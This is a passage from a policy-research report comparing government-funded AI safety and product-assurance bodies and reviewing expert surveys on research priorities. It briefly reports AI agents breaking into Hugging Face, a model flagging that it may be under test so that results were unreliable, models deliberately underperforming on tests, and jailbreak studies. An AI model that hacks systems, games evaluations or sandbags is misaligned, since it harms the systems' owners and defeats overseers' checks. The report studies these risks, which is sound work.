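The laboratory found that no model had crossed a red line. Every model was in the green zone for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research. Most were also green for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, were yellow. Most models were yellow for persuasion. The researchers could not rule out that most were also yellow for biological and chemical risks. The cyberattack finding was soon out of date, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a year later.

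Nearly everything in this report is advanced-AI risk research under the strict definition. The report is better evidence against the hypothesis than the AI-race paper from Wallonia, where the research began before the regional grant. A laboratory backed by local government produced this report several years after opening. The city may have asked for the research or only left the laboratory free to do it. In either case, economic aims did not keep the laboratory from studying the subject.

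The Shanghai laboratory is a large organisation that mainly builds AI, and its risk work is a small part of what it does. Companies that build advanced models also test them for danger, because they need to know what they are releasing. The laboratory may have studied frontier risk for the same reason, which would not apply to a centre that only inspects other people's products.

Beijing has a more specialised body, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which opened in 2024 with the city's support. Its director, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the United Nations Security Council in 2023 that AI might one day threaten human survival. The city therefore probably chose someone already interested in the subject, as medical funders mostly do.

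One of the institute's projects, PandaGuard, studies jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules. In 2025 the researchers tested 49 models with 19 attack methods and 12 defences. No defence was best in every respect, and the automatic judges of whether an attack had succeeded disagreed often enough to affect the results. PandaGuard fits both categories of safety research, because a company needs to know whether its chatbot will insult customers and a government needs to know whether the safeguards on a model that can help make weapons will hold.

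Both cities have many companies that build general-purpose models, so smart specialisation would predict their support for this research. China's national leadership had also called for stronger oversight of AI safety in 2024, and city officials have good reason to follow national priorities. The Chinese cases therefore do not show that a city would support this work on its own initiative.

### Twelve bodies side by side

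The table includes the seven programmes and centres from earlier sections. "Early access" means access to leading models before release. The start date is the year of the founding decision or launch, whichever better marks when the agenda took shape.

| Body | Funder's main purpose | Host | Start | Early access | Main topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified AI | Regional economy | Fraunhofer IAIS | 2019 | None known | Testing AI applications |
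| DLR institute | Research with market aims | German Aerospace Center | 2020 | None known | Transport, data exchange, physics |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Local and national AI industry | Independent laboratory | 2020 | Its own models | Building models; frontier risk |
| Confiance.ai | National industry | IRT SystemX | 2021 | None known | Assurance of industrial AI |
| ARIAC | Regional economy | Walloon universities and research centres | 2021 | None known | Trusted AI, medicine, software tools |
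| CERTAIN | Regional economy | DFKI | 2023 | None known | Guarantees and certificates |
| THETA | Regional economy | Tulsa Innovation Labs | 2023 | None known | Testing and securing drones |
| British institute | National security | Science and technology department | 2023 | Yes | Misuse, control, alignment |
| Beijing institute | Safety and local AI industry | City-backed institute | 2024 | None known | Jailbreaks, governance |
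| South Korean institute | Safety and competitiveness | ETRI | 2024 | None known | Bias, deepfakes, alignment |
| Adelaide centre | Productivity and research | University and CSIRO | 2024 | None known | Evaluation, causal AI |
| German institute | National security | Two federal agencies | 2026 | Uncertain | Cybersecurity, loss of control |

The purpose column is the most simplified. Nearly every government in the table hopes AI will grow its economy, including the two that funded their institutes mainly for security.

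### Could the AI Act explain the pattern?

The EU AI Act might explain the emphasis on product assurance even without regional funding, but it cannot have started the work in North Rhine-Westphalia, where the plan for a test catalogue came almost two years before the European Commission proposed the Act. An expert group advising the Commission had published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in April 2019, and these may have influenced the work, although voluntary guidelines create much less demand for certificates than a law does.

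Geography is another reason to doubt that the Act is a full explanation. The Act does not apply to most of THETA's and the Adelaide centre's work, though a drone maker in Tulsa would have to comply if it wanted to sell certain AI systems in Europe. THETA's plans centred on American cybersecurity certification, which it would have had reason to pursue even if the EU had never passed a law on AI.

The Act probably reinforced the pattern in Europe. IRT SystemX used it to argue for Confiance.ai, and CERTAIN opened while EU institutions were still negotiating the text. The Act may also have discouraged national work on advanced AI by making the EU's AI Office responsible for overseeing general-purpose models. A regional official could reasonably conclude that Brussels was already handling those models. The German government did not draw that conclusion. One reason, according to Pralle and colleagues,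 is that the Act covers harm across the EU market, while each member state remains responsible for its own national security.

### Expertise and access to models

The host's existing expertise explains more of the cases than the Act does. For the DLR institute, Tulsa, Adelaide and the Beijing institute, someone who knew only the staff's earlier work could have predicted much of the agenda.

Expertise does less to explain why the Federal Office for Information Security and DFKI have worked in both fields. Expertise also depends partly on the funder's purpose, because funders choose hosts. A ministry that wants results for local factories will look for an applied research institute, and one that wants advice on cyberattacks will look for a security agency. If purpose determines the host and the host determines the topics, comparing only bodies with similar hosts would hide part of the hypothesized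 effect.

Access to models explains some of the difference in methods. Only a body that can examine a model before release can warn a government about it in advance, and Britain's institute has this advantage over every regional centre in the table. But researchers can study deception, jailbreaks and monitoring in models that anyone can download. Fraunhofer IAIS helped to train its own, so lack of access cannot be the main reason Certified AI kept to applications.

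Access to unreleased models also depends partly on a body's mandate. A developer may show such a model to a national security body because that body can help it find dangerous flaws, but it has much less reason to show the model to a centre that certifies drones. Access, like expertise, may therefore be one way a funder's purpose affects the research agenda, rather than a rival explanation.

### The effect of starting early

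Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few governments thought of losing control of AI as a practical problem, so bodies that started earlier had reason to concentrate on narrower systems, such as those used in cameras and vehicles. This explanation fits Certified AI and the DLR institute, and it fits Confiance.ai particularly well, since its roadmap predated ChatGPT.

Start date explains the agendas of the later regional centres less well. CERTAIN, THETA and the Adelaide centre all started after ChatGPT, as did CSIA, the French successor programme. None of them names loss of control as a main topic, although some of their evaluation work could be useful for studying it. The Shanghai laboratory started in 2020 and took up frontier risk later, so a body that starts early can still change its agenda.

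The table includes no bodies that governments founded for security reasons before 2022, so we cannot separate the effect of the security bodies' purpose from the effect of their age. Comparing only bodies that started in 2023 or later partly reduces this problem. In that group, the two security institutes work on advanced-AI risk, the three regional centres mostly do not, and the mixed-purpose institutes in South Korea and Beijing do at least some work on it.

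### How much twelve cases can prove

Five of the twelve bodies explicitly work on advanced-AI risk: the British, German, South Korean and Beijing institutes and the Shanghai laboratory. Both bodies whose purpose is mainly security are among these five. If purpose were unrelated to topic, the chance of this would be 5/12 × 4/11, or about 15%, which is too high to rule out coincidence.

If one counts the South Korean and Chinese bodies as safety-funded instead of growth-funded, all five safety-funded bodies would work on advanced-AI risk and none of the other seven would. The probability of a perfect match arising by chance falls to 1 in 792. The apparent strength of the evidence therefore depends almost entirely on how one classifies three bodies whose funders wanted both safety and growth.

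The same calculation for founding dates gives a weaker result. Seven of the twelve bodies were founded after ChatGPT's release, including four of the five that work on advanced-AI risk. An overlap at least that large would occur by chance about 25% of the time.

Both calculations treat the bodies as a random sample, which they are not. AI safety institutes by definition study the risks of advanced models, so it is partly circular to find that they study those risks more than certification programmes do. A fair sample would include everything governments pay for in the name of AI security, and much of that is product assurance too. For example, DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran a programme called Assured Autonomy to develop safety guarantees for vehicles and other machines with learned components. Its purpose was military, but most of the problems it studied were similar to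 those at Confiance.ai.

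## Expert surveys and research reviews: what is gained and what is neglected

If economic-development money does move research toward product assurance, that would be a loss only if the research it crowded out was worth more. One can judge this by asking experts which problems deserve funding, or by counting what companies and universities already publish. Most of the areas that experts rank highest involve research on advanced models. But the main survey barely covered the work that regional centres do, and the publication counts give conflicting results about what is neglected.

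### The 2025 expert survey

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security for *Expert Survey*. Fifty-three did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Of the 43 who described themselves, about half were academics and only one worked mainly for a government.

Respondents chose the fields they knew and rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with two statements about each area. The statement on importance was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The statement on tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. That sum is close to the budget of the whole Rhineland call. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise"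 score out of 25.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring language-model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
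| 14 | Evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.40 |
| 35 | Uncertainty estimation | 3.75 | 3.75 | 14.06 |
| 40 | Explainability | 4.00 | 3.43 | 13.71 |
| 54 | Formal verification | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 |
| 65 | Robustness to adversarial changes in the input | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 |
| 76 | Mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

The core techniques of Confiance.ai and Certified AI are uncertainty estimation, explainability, formal verification and robustness, and all four rank well below the top. A funder who trusted the ranking would move money from robustness tests to monitoring agents.

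However, the experts rated these techniques mainly with language models in mind. Driverless cars, drones and image recognition, which make up much of the work in Ulm and Tulsa, were in a separate category for other systems. So few people rated the four areas in that category that O'Brien and colleagues left them all out of the ranking. The 29 areas they left out also included auditing and software for regulatory compliance. Much of the regional centres' work therefore has no score in the survey.

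The definition of importance also puts product assurance at a disadvantage. A bad weld might kill a driver, but outside aviation few single product failures kill more than 100 people. A ministry that cared equally about 100 single-death accidents and one accident with 100 deaths would need a different scale.

The exact order of the areas means little, because only three people rated the importance of the top one. All three gave it a 5, and if one had given it a 4, it would have dropped to third. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people whose papers they had cited as examples of each area, so many respondents may have rated their own speciality. The most reliable result is probably for the sixth-ranked area, detecting hidden abilities, which includes catching models that deliberately do badly on tests. Sixteen people rated it, more than any other area, and they agreed unusually closely.

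The experts thought it very important to control access to a model's parameters (4.75) and to secure the hardware and software supply chain (4.57), but doubted that $10 million would achieve much in either area (2.75 and 3.00). O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years. A region could create technical jobs and meet one of the experts' priorities by building secure computing facilities.

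Experts also disagree about how severe the risks are. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the typical estimate of expected harm was "substantial" for most risks, but respondents differed sharply over the chance of catastrophe. They disagreed more about misalignment and dangerous capabilities than about many other risks, because there are no past cases to use in estimating how often these would occur. A ministry that prefers to prevent familiar product failures is therefore not going against an expert consensus.

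A funder also needs to know how much others are already doing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) includes this in its measure of cost-effectiveness, but O'Brien and colleagues did not include it in their promise score. To find out, a funder has to look at what researchers publish.

### What companies and universities leave out

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, from January 2022 to July 2024, on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse. Delaney and colleagues searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, and put each paper into the category that fitted best. Better use of human feedback in training accounted for 39%, interpretability of models' internal workings for 24%, robustness for 13% and safety evaluations for 11%. No paper was mainly about risks from interactions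 between AI systems, or about controlling a model that might work against its developer.

Companies leave some research unpublished, so Delaney and colleagues also considered whether reputation, regulation or a better product would give a company reason to do each kind of work. They expected three areas to stay neglected:

- building small, deliberately misaligned models to study, which could bring bad publicity and legal liability
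- safety among multiple agents, where it is hard to blame any one company for a failure
- safety by design, meaning new kinds of AI whose safety someone could prove, which may take too long to pay off

They thought companies would do more on control if outsiders showed it was promising. O'Brien and colleagues report that Google DeepMind has since endorsed the approach. The count of zero for multiple agents was too low, because the search missed some relevant DeepMind work. Still, the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents suggests the subject deserved more attention than it got.

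The review gives a public funder some reason to avoid funding robustness research, since companies already want robust models to sell for higher-stakes uses. Safety by design is a better candidate. It is also the neglected area closest to the skills of certification institutes, some of which already work on mathematical proofs about software. A British government research agency has put £59 million into one version of it. Funding it would still be a gamble, because O'Brien's respondents disagreed more about verifiable AI architectures than about any other area they ranked.

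A newer count, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), finds a different gap, in research on risks in real use. It examined 9,439 papers on generative AI by five large companies and six American universities, from January 2020 to March 2025, and searched titles and abstracts for terms connected with these risks, such as medical settings, finance, misinformation, persuasion and false answers. After dividing credit among co-authors' institutions, it found that papers with these terms made up only 4% of the companies' output and 6% of the universities'. The companies contributed nine papers on medicine in that period.

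The two reviews are compatible because their researchers looked for different things. Delaney and colleagues included only work on large-scale risks, so they could not have found that companies neglect medical errors. Strauss and colleagues set out to study what happens after a product's release, and they regard the companies' interest in existential risk as part of the problem. The roughly 17 ARIAC doctoral students in medicine may be working in a neglected field by Strauss and colleagues' count, at least if they study generative AI. Neither review covers factory inspection.

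The most recent statement of priorities, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), also leaves out product assurance for narrow systems. It drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, covers only general-purpose AI, and gives self-driving cars as an example of what is out of scope. The contributors include several people from the Shanghai laboratory and one from Inria, which helped found Confiance.ai, but nobody identified as working for DLR, DFKI or Fraunhofer. The omission reflects the organisers' choice of subject rather than a comparison in which the contributors found product assurance less valuable.

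### Scarce researchers and similar names

People who worry about the tilt toward product assurance often start from the shortage of specialists, which O'Brien and colleagues list among the main obstacles to progress. Of the 31 respondents who favoured research on anticipating dangerous capabilities, five wrote that the main bottleneck was a lack of funding for top talent. If money limits hiring, a secure certification job could attract someone who would have studied deceptive models if anyone had offered a salary for it.

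Another worry is that a government may see "safety" in an institute's name and conclude that it has dealt with the whole subject. The DLR Institute for AI Safety and Security has almost the same name as Germany's new national institute but does different work. A member of parliament who heard about the DLR institute's opening in 2022 could easily have thought that Germany was already studying loss of control over AI.

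The German case also counts against this worry about false reassurance, since the government founded the national institute anyway. It did so almost three years after Britain, but the delay could have many causes. Good evidence for the worry would be a budget debate or ministry memo in which an official cited a certification centre as a reason not to fund research on advanced AI. Avrin's statement about Confiance.ai and "highly advanced AI models" shows how such a misunderstanding might begin, but not that any official acted on one.

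### A product test for a general-purpose agent

A more technical objection is that product assurance assumes a fixed purpose and known operating conditions. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes domain-specific agents, which have a fixed range of tasks and only the tools they need, from general-purpose agents such as Claude Code and OpenClaw, which can edit files, run commands and use the internet.

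Suppose a pump manufacturer buys a general-purpose agent, and its engineers try to assess it as Renault's engineers would assess a weld camera. They first write down its purpose, which is to keep maintenance records up to date. Within a month, staff are also using it to write software, compare suppliers and answer customers. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), which Heidy Khlaaf first published in 2023, recommends a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general model. With 30 uses, the engineers would need 30 assessments, and another for each new use. That is laborious but possible. However, the agent may be able to hack in all 30 uses, and none of the assessments need mention this because nobody intends to use the agent for hacking.

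Next, the engineers define the operating conditions. The bottle counter had only 100 combinations to test, but an agent that chooses among 20 tools at each of ten steps has about 10 trillion possible sequences, not counting what it types into each tool. One of those tools runs any program the agent writes, so the engineers could never list every condition.

Robustness testing has a similar problem. Engineers can measure the blur in a photograph, but they have no obvious scale for how far a reworded request to the agent is from normal. Attackers will also look for wordings that the engineers did not try. Casper and colleagues describe a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems.

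The last step is a monitor that stops the system when it leaves its stated conditions. This is important because, according to *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), running an agent outside its certified domain invalidates every guarantee that depends on that domain. But a monitor for the pump company's agent would have to recognise a harmful sequence of steps even if each step looked harmless.

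Unlike a weld camera, a language model may recognize that it is being tested, so even a good test result can be misleading. When Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, evaluated Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo concluded the results were not reliable evidence of alignment.

The engineers can still use the method if they restrict the agent. If they remove the command line and the internet connection and leave three tools that only read and update maintenance records, the agent becomes domain-specific, and they can list most of what it might do. They can also examine the software that confines it. Casper and colleagues say that formal methods might prove safety properties of containment, although current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most capable models themselves behave. Product assurance is therefore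 quite useful to a company that is willing to restrict its agent, but much less useful to a government that needs to know what the unrestricted model could do.

### Harms that are already happening

Defenders of product assurance can answer that present harms matter whether or not the research helps with future ones. Casper and colleagues cite a UNICEF estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images manipulated into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. They consider the science of preventing such abuse fairly mature, and see the main obstacles as a lack of standardisation, limited adoption and safeguards that users can easily remove. They also think developers could probably have prevented some recent incidents with existing methods, such as monitoring their systems and attacking them to find weaknesses. Standards bodies and certifiers are well suited to getting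 companies to adopt known methods, which a research programme on future models would not do.

This is a good argument for assurance in general, but a weaker one for the programmes funded with regional money. For example, a method for inspecting welds does not reduce harm from deepfakes. To show that those programmes reduce present harm, researchers would need to compare accidents or serious errors in certified products with those in similar uncertified ones. The closest result from the programmes described earlier is Air Liquide's lower counting error at night, but that result concerns stock control.

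### Methods that might carry over

Some assurance research may help with advanced AI without anyone planning it. *Assured Autonomy* (2025), a paper that shares its name with the DARPA programme, argues that AI agents in business operations need robustness to changing conditions and stress tests for rare disasters. It proposes judging an agent's decision rules against the worst disturbance within a defined set, much like testing a weld camera up to a maximum blur. Both methods require somebody to define the set, which is a weakness when the agent is general-purpose.

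Evidence of transfer would be stronger if a team testing an advanced model adopted a tool from Confiance.ai or Certified AI and found it better than what it already had. The programmes described earlier include no known case of this. CSIA's move into generative AI will test whether the French methods work on chatbots, and success would be some evidence of transfer.

Methods also don't necessarily spread by themselves. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences. It compared safety research on subjects such as scheming and existential risk with ethics research on present harms, including bias and flaws in production systems. About 83% of the links in its network stayed within one of the two groups. Product assurance differs from AI ethics, but it too has its own conferences, partners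 and vocabulary, so people who study deception could easily miss a useful result from Saarbrücken.

Procedures may carry over better than algorithms. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long examined whether a whole organisation stays safe when a person makes a mistake or a component fails. Casper and colleagues want AI companies to do the same, and report that such audits are still uncommon. An engineer who has certified flight software knows how to trace a hazard through an organisation and argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and neither skill requires the product to have a single purpose.

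### What the money displaces

The money might otherwise have funded no safety research. Officials could have spent the Rhineland's coal-transition funds on business parks or robotics, but the federal law barred them from sending the money to an alignment laboratory in London. If they would otherwise have built a road, funding camera certification took nothing from research on advanced AI.

The ERDF grant itself may displace nothing, but the argument is weaker for the matching money that the project needs, which the university had been free to spend elsewhere. If a university puts €1 million of its own funds into a €10 million certification laboratory, it can no longer spend that money on a chair in AI alignment. Professors also have limited time to supervise students, so those who supervise students on the project have less time for others.

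A programme could draw some people away from research on advanced AI (displacement) and still help that research, if enough of its other work is useful there (transfer). As an invented example, suppose a programme employs 100 people, two of whom would otherwise have studied risks from advanced AI. If 5% of the work of the other 98 is useful in that field, the field loses two people's work and gains the equivalent of almost five. If none of it is useful there, the field loses two people's work and gains nothing.

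Estimating the real numbers would require the job histories of a programme's staff, the other offers they had, and the university's budget before and after the grant. The funding studies in medicine suggest that little is displaced, but comparable figures for AI centres would have to include doctoral students.

### Agents as products

Current products and advanced AI are also becoming harder to distinguish. Casper and colleagues describe agents as widely deployed and say that doubts about their reliability and security are a leading obstacle to adoption. An economic-development ministry that wants local firms to use AI therefore has a commercial reason to fund agent monitoring, which O'Brien's respondents ranked fourth. Regional centres can also work on fairly advanced systems without special access, because the best downloadable models are only about 3 to 12 months behind the leading ones.

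If this is right, new regional funding calls should include work on agents, and the centres' papers should shift from cameras to systems that plan and act. North Rhine-Westphalia's innovation competition and Adelaide's renamed evaluation theme are early signs of this, but the publication records end too early to show whether researchers have changed what they work on.

Commercial demand will not fully close the gap, because developers first use their most capable models inside their own companies, where the models help build and check their successors without external oversight. At that stage there is no product on the market, no customer who wants a certificate and no local supplier for a regional ministry to support.
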